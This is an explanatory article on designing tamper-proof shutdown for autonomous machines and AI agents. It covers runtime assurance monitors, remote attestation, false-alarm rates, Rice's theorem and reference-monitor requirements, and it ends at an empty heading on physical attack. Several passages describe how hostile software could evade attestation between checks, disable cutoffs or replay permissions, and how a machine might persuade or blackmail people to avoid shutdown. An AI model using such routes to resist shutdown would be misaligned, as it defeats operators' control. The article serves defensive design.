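# Tamper-proof shutdown of autonomous machines

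## The problem of stopping a machine that runs its own off switch

Tamper-proof shutdown means stopping an autonomous machine in a way that its own software cannot alter, block or delay. An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. Examples include networked cameras and sensors, driverless vehicles, rockets, and AI agents, which are programs in data centres that carry out tasks by operating other software. Engineers have fitted dangerous machinery with off switches for generations, but an autonomous machine's off switch is often part of the program that runs everything else, so a fault in that program can also disable the switch.

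An operator who wants to recall a drone patrolling the fence around a depot sends it the command "return and shut down". The drone's radio receives the message, but every later step depends on the flight software, which has to decode the message, check that it came from the operator, rank it above the patrol task, plot a route home from an estimate of the drone's position, land, and switch off the motors. If the part of the software that reads messages has hung while the part that flies the patrol route still works, the command goes unread and the drone flies on. If the position estimate is wrong by two kilometres, the drone carries out the command but could land on a road. An intruder might also have replaced the software with a version that discards the command and reports a successful landing.

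When a drone's own software carries out the shutdown command, a hung process is enough to block it. An intruder who has taken over the software could also block it deliberately. The operator's screen is little help in detecting either failure, because the confirmation that the drone has landed comes from the same software that may have failed.

Adding a stop button does not help if the button only signals the software it is meant to stop. A short press on a laptop's power button sends a request to the operating system, and a frozen operating system never processes it. Holding the button down for several seconds makes separate circuitry cut the power, whatever the operating system is doing. The drone in the example has only the equivalent of the short press. A separate power cutoff would work even if the drone's software did not respond, but a drone that loses power in the air falls on whatever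 is below.

### Rules that people write and rules that devices generate

A drone can also work perfectly and follow a bad instruction, so it matters who writes the instructions. Operators of large networks cannot steer every device by hand, so many use policy-based management, which keeps the rules that govern a system separate from the system itself. Boutaba and Aib, in *Policy-Based Management*, trace the idea back to security models of the late 1960s. A policy is usually an event-condition-action rule, under which a device performs a certain action when a certain event occurs and a certain condition holds. For example, when a battery reading arrives (event) and the charge is below a quarter (condition), the drone flies back to base (action). A person can read such a rule, test it, and use it to predict what the drone will do.

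The drawback of rule-based management is that a manager must predict future conditions and define the rules for them in advance, as Verma, Calo and colleagues (2017) observed in *Generative Policy model for Autonomic Management*. They wanted devices to have more freedom of action without losing the consistency and compliance that had made this approach successful. *Generative Policy Architecture for Access Control Use Case* explains that in the conventional arrangement, a refinement process turns what people want into rules for machines, and the managed system cannot define rules of its own. The generative policy model lets the system define its own rules.

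*A Cognitive Policy Framework for Next-Generation Distributed Federated Systems* was motivated by military coalitions. It describes autonomous groups of devices working where communications may be fragmented. A device that has lost contact with headquarters cannot request a new rule.

*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) describes how a device can generate its own policy rules. People give the device a policy generator and a description of its context. The description is usually a graph of the types of device and service it is likely to encounter, with the expected attributes of each type. The generator can be a template with blanks to fill or a formal grammar that defines the possible rules. When the device detects that another device has joined the system, left it or changed its role, it runs the generator to produce rules for the new situation.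 If the change goes beyond anything in the training examples, the developers may need to collect new data and retrain the generating model.

That proviso matters for safety because a generated rule is most likely to be wrong in situations unlike the training examples. In the settings these researchers have in mind, the device may then also be out of radio contact. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) calls it crucial that such systems understand the bounds within which they can operate, given their capabilities, their environment and the safety requirements. But a bound that exists only in the device's software is exposed to the same faults as the rest of that software.

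A machine that generates its own rules may also generate the rules on who can switch it off. *The Generative Policy Approach for Dynamic Collaboration in Coalition Environments* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, 2018) shows how devices on a mission could create their own access-control policies with only high-level guidance from people. These policies determine who may send a device which requests, including a stop command. If a drone generates the rule on who may land it, one bad rule can lock out the operator, even without an intruder or a crash. Designers can and should exempt the stop command from generation, but the exemption lasts only as long as the software enforcing it stays sound, which is the same problem the patrol drone has. The architecture in *Generating Client Side Policies for Cyber-Physical Safety* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) also has this problem, because an internet-connected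 physical system generates the policies for its own protection. This may well help against outside attacks, but a fault in the generator would compromise the protection too.

Several of these researchers addressed the danger in *How to prevent Skynet from forming* (Calo, Verma and colleagues, 2018), a paper named after the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. They ask how armed forces can have the benefits of AI while ensuring that no such system ever turns against humanity. Seraphin Calo and Dinesh Verma of IBM, Elisa Bertino of Purdue University, John Ingham of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and Greg Cirincione of the US Army Research Laboratory presented the paper at a conference on distributed computing in Vienna in July 2018. It came out of DAIS ITA, a US-UK research alliance that ran from 2016 to 2021 and whose consortium IBM led (DAIS ITA, *Final Report*,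 2021).

Calo and his co-authors treat Skynet as a problem of device management. Their paper discusses mechanisms that could keep intelligent devices from becoming "malignant" when those devices manage themselves and set their own policies. This account relies only on the abstract, which does not list the mechanisms, so the methods described later for deactivating one device or controlling a collection of them should not be attributed to the paper. The framing is still useful because it shifts attention from what goals a machine might have to the more tractable question of who writes its rules and who can overrule them.

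One of the five later proposed a remedy quite different from an off switch. In *Can N-Version Decision-Making Prevent the Rebirth of HAL 9000 in Military Camo?*, Matei and Bertino (2019) suggest having several AIs check one another's decisions. They worry about an AI that would complete its mission even if its human operators died as a result, and they hope the scheme will encourage AIs to accept criticism and censoring. It might make bad decisions rarer, but it does not help an operator whose machine has stopped taking part in the checking.

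AI agents have taken the move from written to generated rules much further. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts them with an autonomous spacecraft, which may operate for years beyond human control but follows mission plans whose contingency branches its developers wrote beforehand. An agent built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots) plans its actions as it runs, and must also work out what a tool will do and whether an action is reversible. Because there is no finished policy to inspect in advance, developers have to verify the generator instead. This is much harder than reading a list of rules, because they must vouch for whatever the generator might produce in circumstances nobody has listed. A shutdown mechanism that works under any policy does not depend on completing that verification.

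Designers can also move the rules back outside the agent's own loop. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents with physical bodies, keeps them in explicit sets that people can inspect. Robotics engineers and safety officers write the rules or derive them from existing safety standards, and may later refine them using audit records and field experience. Whether this secures the off switch depends on whether the agent can reach the component that enforces the rules.

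### Terms

A *bad state* is a condition of the machine or its surroundings that leads to harm unless someone intervenes. The drone with the wrong position estimate is in a bad state well before it hits anything. A *safe state* is a condition in which a stopped machine does no further harm. The drone is in a safe state when it is on the ground, clear of people, with its motors off. Cutting the power often puts a machine in a safe state, but not when the machine is in flight.

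*Deactivation* means removing a machine's ability to act by cutting its power, forcing a reset or withdrawing its permission to run. The *kill mechanism* is everything needed to stop the machine regardless of what its software does: a trigger, a signal path, and the part that acts. A relay on the battery lead can be the part that acts, but it is useless if the command to open it travels through the flight software.

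The *trigger* is the event that sets off the mechanism. It can be a command, a sensor reading, or the absence of an expected message. A *dead-man trigger* stops the machine when nobody renews its permission to continue, provided that the software cannot cancel the timer. Sterritt's *Apoptotic Computing* describes a similar idea for self-managing computer systems, "programmed death by default", and models it on apoptosis, the controlled process by which living cells destroy themselves.

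*Tamper-proof* means that a stated adversary cannot alter, block or delay the mechanism. The adversary must be named because a thief with a screwdriver may quickly disable a relay that faulty flight software cannot tamper with.

### Deactivation, recovery, containment and ordinary shutdown

The operator asked the patrol drone for an ordinary shutdown, in which the software receives a request and carries it out. This lets the software save its data, finish a delicate movement or pick a landing spot first. It is the better way to stop a machine that is working properly, so operators will use it nearly all the time. Deactivation is for cases where the request fails, or where it would be too dangerous to wait and see whether it fails.

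Recovery, unlike deactivation, aims to get the machine running again with approved software. A forced reset can do both. It deactivates the machine while the reset lasts, and recovery begins if approved software then starts. If the faulty software restarts instead, the reset has done little more than pause the machine.

*TinyAC* (2025) describes a small networked device that handles its own sensor faults. A detector on the device watches the sensor readings for spikes, dropouts and gaps. When it finds a fault, a managing program on the device disables the sensor, and the application switches to a preset fallback without a restart. This is a sensible way to handle a broken thermometer, but it assumes that the managing program is working correctly, which a kill mechanism cannot assume.

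Containment leaves the machine running but cuts it off from what it could harm. *IDIoT* (2017) describes a system for household devices that filters their outgoing connections and drops any that the device does not need for its essential work. A surveillance camera can still upload video to its storage provider, but it cannot send traffic to Twitter or Reddit. This lets even a vulnerable camera keep working, and if it can do harm only over the network, containment may be nearly as good as stopping it. Blocking a drone's network traffic, however, leaves its rotors turning and may cut the operator's own link to it.

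The line between containment and deactivation is harder to see when the machine is software and stopping it means withdrawing permission. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) sorts the tools that AI agents use into six states: learning, trusted, monitored, restricted, revoked and deregistered. Restriction is a form of containment, while revocation counts as deactivation if the tool truly cannot run without permission. A trusted tool must pass through the monitored and restricted states before it can be revoked, with a minimum stay before each downgrade so that operators have time to assess the problem. An operator can chain these steps together through a deliberate change of policy. The delay protects against hasty decisions when a tool's quality is slipping, but it is a defect when a machine is already doing harm, so a kill mechanism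 needs a path without a compulsory wait.

Whether a kill mechanism works therefore depends on whether a person or an instrument can recognise the bad state, whether people can stop the machine regardless of its software, and whether stopping it ends the harm. Turning off any one machine's motors may not end *group harm*, which several machines produce together while each alone is in an acceptable state. Celik, Tan and McDaniel point out in *IOTGUARD* that interactions among devices are often the real cause of safety violations.

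## What counts as a bad state, and who can recognise it

To build a trigger, an engineer must define "leads to harm unless someone intervenes" in terms of things an instrument can measure. Control engineers begin with the machine's *state*, a list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. For a vehicle heading towards a wall, its distance from the wall and its speed are enough. The *state space* is the set of all values the list could take.

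*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines two sets of states. The *acceptable set*, which the paper calls the constraint set, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The *recoverable set*, which it calls the safe set, lies inside the acceptable set and is usually smaller. It contains the states from which a given stopping action keeps the machine acceptable from then on. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is still in the acceptable set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the recoverable set because no braking can prevent the collision.

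A state is bad if it is already outside the acceptable set, or if the machine's own controller will later take the machine outside that set. A kill mechanism can prevent the harm only if it triggers while the bad state is still in the recoverable set, because after that even the stopping action ends in harm.

### The last moment to stop

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), its kill mechanism takes 0.5 s to apply the brakes once triggered, and the brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s². During the delay it covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 225/10 = 22.5 m. The vehicle therefore needs 30 m to stop, and its recoverable set consists of every combination of clear distance d and speed v for which d ≥ 0.5v + v²/10.

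If the trigger fires at 25 m, the vehicle has touched nothing and is still in the acceptable set. But after the delay it has only 17.5 m left to brake, and it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

The figure of 30 m also depends on the vehicle holding its speed during the delay, but faulty software may accelerate it. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes engage, it needs about 35 m to stop. If it holds its speed during the delay but a wet road halves the braking force, it needs 52.5 m. A monitor that checks ten times a second may also detect the boundary up to 1.5 m late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

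The recoverable set depends on the stopping action as well as the machine. Better brakes enlarge it. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot brake to a halt in the air, so its designers may define the set as the states from which it can still reach a safe holding circle.

For the wall, the boundary can be written in one line of algebra. For an aircraft, engineers can try to compute the whole set of safe states in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this may be intractable for complex machines. Engineers can instead have the stopping action simulated from the current state while the machine runs, and check that it ends in a small region already known to be safe. This method handles changing surroundings better, but the forecast becomes more sensitive to errors as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

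### Handing control to a trusted backup

*Runtime assurance* places this test between a machine's controller and its motors. The best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine most of the time, and engineers don't need to have proved it safe. A simple monitor checks its commands, and a backup controller that engineers trust can take over.

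In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues give, the switching rule runs on every control cycle. The complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor computes the state that command would lead to by the next cycle. If that state is in the recoverable set, the command goes to the motors; otherwise, the backup's command goes instead.

The machine stays safe if it starts in the recoverable set and the model used for the prediction is accurate. Every command that passes the check then keeps it in that set, and so does the backup, by the definition of the set. This holds whatever the complex controller proposes.

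The designer must also decide when the complex controller regains control of the machine. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the boundary. The backup can instead keep control until a separate condition is met, such as a human-supervised computer reset. A kill mechanism needs this separate condition, because faulty software that regained control would probably return the machine straight to the boundary.

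The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, which stops a pilot from flying into the ground, is an extensively tested example. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and if that path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights, over 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in a test phase that ended that year. The system entered service in September 2014, and AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions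 of this kind, though that is the developer's own figure.

This record is strong evidence that a simple monitor can safely overrule a capable controller at the last moment, but weaker evidence about a hostile controller. The pilot can switch Auto GCAS off, and the system will not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Both design choices are sensible with a pilot aboard, but hostile software could exploit either to disable a kill mechanism.

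*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a hostile controller. In September 2024, a test pilot in a modified F-16 deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the safety system kept the aircraft inside its geofence and altitude limits. The measured g-forces exceeded their limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the model. Even this small error shows why the boundary needs a margin. The system blends the pilot's commands with the backup's rather than switching between them, and in the altitude test the pilot always kept some control. Blending suits a pilot, but a kill mechanism has to remove the controller's influence altogether.

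Runtime assurance requires proving other components correct instead of the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An intruder who can rewrite the monitor can defeat all of this protection.

Engineers can check the backup while the machine runs instead of proving it safe in advance, as in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). The backup can then be another neural network, because if its latest plan fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. But this design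 relies even more on the checker, and on how well engineers have described the recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies that description as the constraint on any safe switching logic.

An accurate monitor can also miss a bad state if the definition it uses is too narrow. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a driving system with random faults in its high-level commands and found that checks on the vehicle's immediate safety were not enough to keep it on its proper mission. Similarly, if the definition covers only speed, height and battery charge, a patrol drone that flies smoothly to the wrong village is in an acceptable state. A definition based on one machine's readings also misses states that are bad only because of what other machines are doing.

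### The machine, an outside monitor or a person

Hobbs and colleagues open with an incident that tested three possible judges of a bad state: the pilot, his instructor and the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" at 12,500 feet and again at 11,000 and 9,000. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

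The student had the controls but could no longer judge anything. The instructor judged the situation correctly and in time, but he could operate the controls only through the student. Auto GCAS could assess far less of the situation than the instructor could, but it was connected directly to the flight controls.

A machine has the most data about its own condition and gets it without radio delay, so it may be the first to detect an overheating motor. But one fault can corrupt both its behaviour and its judgement, as with the patrol drone's confirmation of its own landing. A device that sets its own policies, like those Calo and colleagues consider, may also decide what counts as acceptable. An alarm from the machine can therefore be a good reason to stop it, but the machine's report that it is safe should never cancel a stop.

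An outside monitor avoids this problem only to the extent that it is separate from the machine it monitors. If it runs on its own processor but reads the drone's GPS receiver, it has the same position errors as the drone. Even a monitor with its own instruments is limited to the quantities its designers chose to measure.

People can recognise harm that the definition of a bad state leaves out. An operator who sees a delivery vehicle driving through a funeral procession can tell that it should stop, even if no rule mentions funerals. But people react slowly. If the operator in the braking example needs five seconds to notice the problem and press a button, the vehicle's stopping distance grows from 30 m to 105 m.

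A monitor can help a person make the judgement under uncertainty. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) deals with test flights in which nobody can yet predict exactly how the aircraft will respond. The researchers calibrate a monitor on simulated flights to warn the pilot of danger ahead, with statistical control over its errors. How far a pilot can trust those warnings depends on how closely the simulations resemble the real aircraft.

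Whether a person or an automatic monitor should trigger the shutdown depends largely on the time available. An automatic monitor has to stop a machine that is about to hit a wall, because a person cannot react in time. A person can, and often must, step in when harm builds up over minutes or when no designer foresaw it. Since each may catch what the other misses, a kill mechanism can accept a stop command from either.

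### What attestation can vouch for

The operator of a networked camera may worry most that an intruder has replaced its software. Remote attestation gives the operator evidence of which software the camera is running, which speed or position readings cannot provide.

*ERASMUS*, by Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, describes the usual way to check a device's memory. A trusted computer, the *verifier*, sends the device a request. The device computes a cryptographic function of its memory and returns the result, which the verifier checks. In the paper's own scheme, the device first computes a *hash* of its memory, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. It then uses a secret key to compute an authentication code over the hash and the time. The verifier can compare the hash with that of the approved software.

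The device must stop malware from forging this answer. SMART, one of the designs ERASMUS builds on, keeps the attestation code in read-only memory, where malware cannot change it. The code runs from start to finish without interruption, and only this code can read the attestation key.

A matching fingerprint shows that the approved software is present, but not that it behaves well. An approved program with a dangerous bug passes every time. Programs that learn are even harder to check. Suppose a patrol drone's approved software adjusts its route from experience and learns to cut low across a playground. If the verifier measures only the program, the drone passes, because the program has not changed. If the verifier also measures what the drone has learned, the fingerprint changes with every adjustment, and there is no approved value to compare it with. Somebody would have to judge each new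 version without help from attestation.

Attestation can also miss an infection that begins and ends between checks. *CASU* (2022) describes how malware can infect a device, stay active for a while, then erase itself and restore the original software before the next check. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

ERASMUS narrows the gap by having the device measure itself on a schedule and store the results for the verifier to collect later. If a device measures itself every ten minutes and the verifier collects the results every hour, an infection that stays on the device could go unnoticed for up to 70 minutes. An infection that arrives and leaves between two measurements is not detected at all. Carpent and colleagues suggest measuring at irregular intervals that malware cannot predict, which makes it harder for malware to leave before the next measurement.

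*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) goes further with a design called RATA. In one version, a small hardware component records when the device's program memory last changed, and no software can alter that record. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that the verifier compares the recorded time with that of the last authorised change, usually a software update. A later time reveals tampering even if the intruder has restored the original program. The check does not detect bad behaviour that a program learns and stores as data, because the program memory stays the same.

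RATA also detects an intrusion only at the next check, which may be soon enough for a thermometer but is far too late for a vehicle 30 m from a wall. Some systems let a device keep running only while it holds a signed ticket, which it gets by passing attestation. This approach therefore has all the limits of the attestation it uses.

### False alarms in a large fleet

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the machines it stops. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 devices, of which one per day is in a bad state. A monitor detects 99% of bad devices and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of good devices each day. On average, it stops 0.99 bad devices and about ten good ones (9,999 × 0.001) a day. The chance that a stopped device was really bad is therefore 0.99/(0.99 + 10), or about 9%.

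Catching more bad devices would hardly help, because a monitor that caught every one would still make ten wrong stops a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about one wrong stop for each right one. For nine stops in ten to be right, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in 90,000 device-days. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits their performance.

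The time unit of an error rate also matters. A monitor that checks each device once a second makes 86,400 checks per device a day. If its errors are independent, it must misfire on no more than about one check in 86 million to keep each device's daily chance of a misfire to 0.1%.

How many wrong stops an operator can tolerate depends on how much harm a stop does. Restarting a camera is a nuisance, but stopping a lorry on a motorway may kill someone. False alarms can also lead people to disable the shutdown mechanism. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To learn what pilots would count as interference, researchers in a 1995 study had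 them dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then decided that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

More recent testing shows similar caution. Seapower's *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Pilots* reports on a system that takes control from the pilot to avoid terrain. Between 2023 and 2025, one squadron made 32 flights to evaluate the system's logic in dives and recoveries, and another made 16 to look for false warnings and false recoveries. Designers of lift doors, by contrast, can accept many false alarms in order never to miss a person in the doorway, because a door that reopens for no reason is only a minor annoyance.

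One way to cut wrong stops is to require a second monitor to agree. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated, the fleet of 10,000 would have about one wrong stop every hundred days, and the pair would still catch 98% of the bad devices. But the errors may well be related, for example because both monitors read the same GPS signal. Waiting for the second monitor also uses up stopping distance.

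### What Rice's theorem rules out

Examining software in advance and rejecting any program that would ever enter a bad state would be better still, but no test can do this correctly for every program. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a simple example: no general test can determine whether a program adds one to whatever number it receives.

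The proof starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives Rice's theorem from this result, and the same construction works for a drone. For any program P and any input, one can write software that keeps the drone hovering harmlessly while it runs P on that input, and flies the drone into a building if P halts. This software is harmful exactly when P halts. A general test for harmful software would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

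Some researchers draw sweeping conclusions from this theorem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies it to the problem of keeping a superintelligent machine from doing harm. The paper acknowledges that narrower versions of the problem gave rise to formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, but rejects restricted classes of programs as useless for containing a superintelligence. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that since nobody can test an arbitrary AI model for alignment, designers should guarantee alignment through the model's architecture. They would also require the model to halt after finitely many steps. This would limit how long a harmful run could last, though a program can do a lot of damage before it halts.

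The theorem is a serious obstacle to certifying arbitrary software and then running it unsupervised, but much less of an obstacle to stopping a machine. The Simplex monitor only has to check whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after the next command, without predicting what the complex controller will do in the long run. It will therefore sometimes overrule a controller that was about to brake anyway, but a designer can accept some unnecessary interventions.

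The theorem also permits other checks. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that it does not rule out settling particular cases. One can measure whether a vehicle is now less than 30 m from a wall. One can also decide whether a program will issue a forbidden command within its next million steps, on a given input, by running it for a million steps in a simulator. Checking every possible input this way is possible in principle but may take too long. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it does not apply to real devices, which have a finite amount. This exemption is of little practical use, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents.

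Engineers can also restrict the programs they need to check, and a monitor is a good candidate because it can be small and simple. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. They warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supplied a proof that the monitors' code was correct. Its evidence that the monitors would not crash and would use bounded time and memory came from randomised tests and measurements, which can miss a rare failure.

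## What "tamper-proof" requires

Once a monitor or a person has recognised a bad state, the kill mechanism still has to work. Mechanisms that manufacturers call tamper-proof often offer weaker protection than the label implies. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* compares a tamper-resistant device to a bank vault, because its hard or heavy materials slow an attacker. A tamper-responding device is more like a burglar alarm, because it detects an intrusion and acts on it, for example by erasing secret data. A tamper-evident device, such as a case with a seal that tears, only leaves a trace of the attack, which is useless if nobody looks for it.

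Suppose the patrol drone has a power cutoff in a steel box with a seal across the lid. If a technician inspects the seal every Monday and an intruder disables the cutoff on Tuesday, the operator has no working cutoff for six days. But if the box takes 30 minutes to open and a guard checks the drone every 20 minutes, an intruder working alone cannot finish unseen. The cutoff is tamper-proof against that intruder, but not against one whose tools open the box faster or against a guard who tampers with it.

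### A ladder of adversaries

For an autonomous machine, the adversaries that a claim of tamper-proofing may name form a ladder, on which each has the abilities of those before it and some more:

1. Software that fails by accident. It may hang, crash or overwrite the wrong part of memory, but nothing directs the damage at the kill mechanism.
2. Hostile software with full privileges. It can run any instruction the processor allows and change any setting that software can change.
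3. A machine that can also influence people and its surroundings. It can send the operator misleading messages, or get a person or another machine to act for it.
4. Someone with physical access, who can open the case, cut wires and replace parts.

A shutdown mechanism that withstands accidents may still fail under attack. Suppose one memory address in a million holds the setting that disables the drone's cutoff. A program that overwrites a single address at random has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, but hostile software that knows the address needs only one attempt. The US Air Force faced this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, told the Air Force that designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment. Their controls could limit the effects of errors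 but could not withstand a malicious user.

A machine that can influence people does not need a technical flaw to avoid being shut down. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, think it likely that AI systems of human-level ability or beyond could manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They add that giving a small group too much power makes that group a target. Even a well-meaning technician may remove the cutoff after believing a false report that it is faulty. A designer who expects the machine to influence people therefore also has to consider how people with physical access could disable the cutoff.

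The ladder ranks adversaries by ability, not likelihood. A robot lawnmower is far more likely to encounter a thief than to blackmail its owner. A claim of protection against one adversary must also cover every adversary below it on the ladder. A steel box that stops a thief therefore doesn't put the cutoff at the top of the ladder if hostile software can still disable the cutoff.

### Three conditions for a reference monitor

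Anderson's report set out three conditions that also apply well to kill mechanisms. They concern the *reference monitor*, a component that checks a program's attempts to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program may do. The monitor must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A kill mechanism must control every route by which the machine can act, just as the monitor must check every attempt. A relay on the drone's main battery fails this condition if a reserve battery can also drive the motors. For an AI agent, the routes include every running copy and every password that lets it operate other systems. Anderson counts any program that bypasses the monitor as part of the security apparatus, so that program must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By the same reasoning, if the drone has a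 maintenance mode that bypasses the cutoff, the software that controls this mode must meet the same standard as the cutoff.

A reference monitor runs continuously, so some of its faults will show up in ordinary use. A kill mechanism may sit idle for years, so operators have to test it to learn whether it still works.

According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), a tamper-proof mechanism must resist changes made by hand as well as by programs. In a kill mechanism, this protection has to cover the settings, the keys and any clock the mechanism uses. A cutoff with unalterable circuits is no help if software can change its delay from one second to one year. The signal must also be protected from blocking and delay, because even an unaltered mechanism stops nothing if its signal never arrives.

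The mechanism has to be small because otherwise nobody can establish that it works in every case. Anderson's example is the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined ordinary programs to their own areas of memory. Most of the operating system ran with this check suspended, so the hardware did not check every attempt to use memory. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

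A power cutoff can be much simpler. Suppose its controller has 16 bits of memory and four on-off inputs, giving 2^20 (about a million) combinations. If testers can set the memory directly and try a thousand combinations a second, they can check them all in under 18 minutes. Adding a check on signed commands makes the controller too complex to test this way, so engineers would need a mathematical proof for that part. Hiring experts to attack the mechanism is useful but cannot replace exhaustive testing or proof because, as Anderson observes, the system's security is still unknown if they find no flaw.

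### What the mechanism needs

Anderson assumes that a system with a reference monitor can identify its users, that other measures protect its communications and equipment, and that its hardware works. A kill mechanism may have to work in an unattended machine and respond to a radio message, so its designers must provide much of this protection themselves.

The shutdown mechanism needs its own processor, or at least circuitry that does not depend on the main processor. If it shared the main processor, it would be as exposed as the patrol drone's ordinary shutdown command.

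A kill mechanism also needs power that the machine cannot cut off. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996; this is Ross Anderson, not the author of the 1972 report) describes early pay-TV cards that drew the voltage needed to deactivate them from the equipment around them. The broadcaster could send a signal to cancel a channel, but whether it worked depended on equipment in the customer's home. A kill mechanism can carry its own battery, or designers can use a relay that needs power to stay closed, so that a loss of power also stops the machine. The relay suits a factory robot better than a drone in flight.

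The mechanism needs its own receiver, wired to the part that carries out the shutdown, so that its commands don't pass through the machine's main software. Someone can still block a command by jamming the radio channel. A dead-man trigger covers this case because it can stop the machine without receiving a message.

Software should be able to switch the protection on but not off. Many devices need to configure their hardware at start-up, but if privileged software can still change the configuration later, hostile software with full privileges could remove the protection. A latch prevents this by holding the setting until the next reset. The start-up code also needs protection, because it runs before the latch is on.

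Commands need a signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the shutdown mechanism can check. Without one, anyone who can reach the receiver could stop the machine, or order it to resume after the operator has stopped it. The secret key must stay out of the machine's reach. With public-key cryptography, the mechanism stores only a second key that can check signatures but not create them, so reading its memory does not help an intruder forge a command.

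A signature does not show when the operator sent the message. Suppose the drone may fly only while it receives a signed permission every ten minutes. An intruder records Monday's permission and plays it back on Tuesday, after the operator has decided to ground the drone. The signature is genuine, so the drone keeps flying. To prevent this, the operator can number each permission, and the mechanism can reject any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. It must keep that last number where the machine's software cannot reset it. Alternatively, the mechanism can issue a fresh random number that the operator must include in the signed reply. Replaying an old stop command is usually less dangerous than replaying an old permission, but an intruder can still use it to put a machine out of service at a chosen moment.

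Finally, no step may require the machine's cooperation. If the mechanism waits for the main software to save its files or acknowledge the command, that software can delay the shutdown indefinitely by not responding. The mechanism can still allow an orderly stop. For example, if cutting the power is safe, it could request an ordinary shutdown and then cut the power ten seconds later, whatever the reply. Confirmation that the machine has stopped should also come from a source independent of the main software, such as a separate sensor that measures the current flowing to the motors.

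### Physical attack

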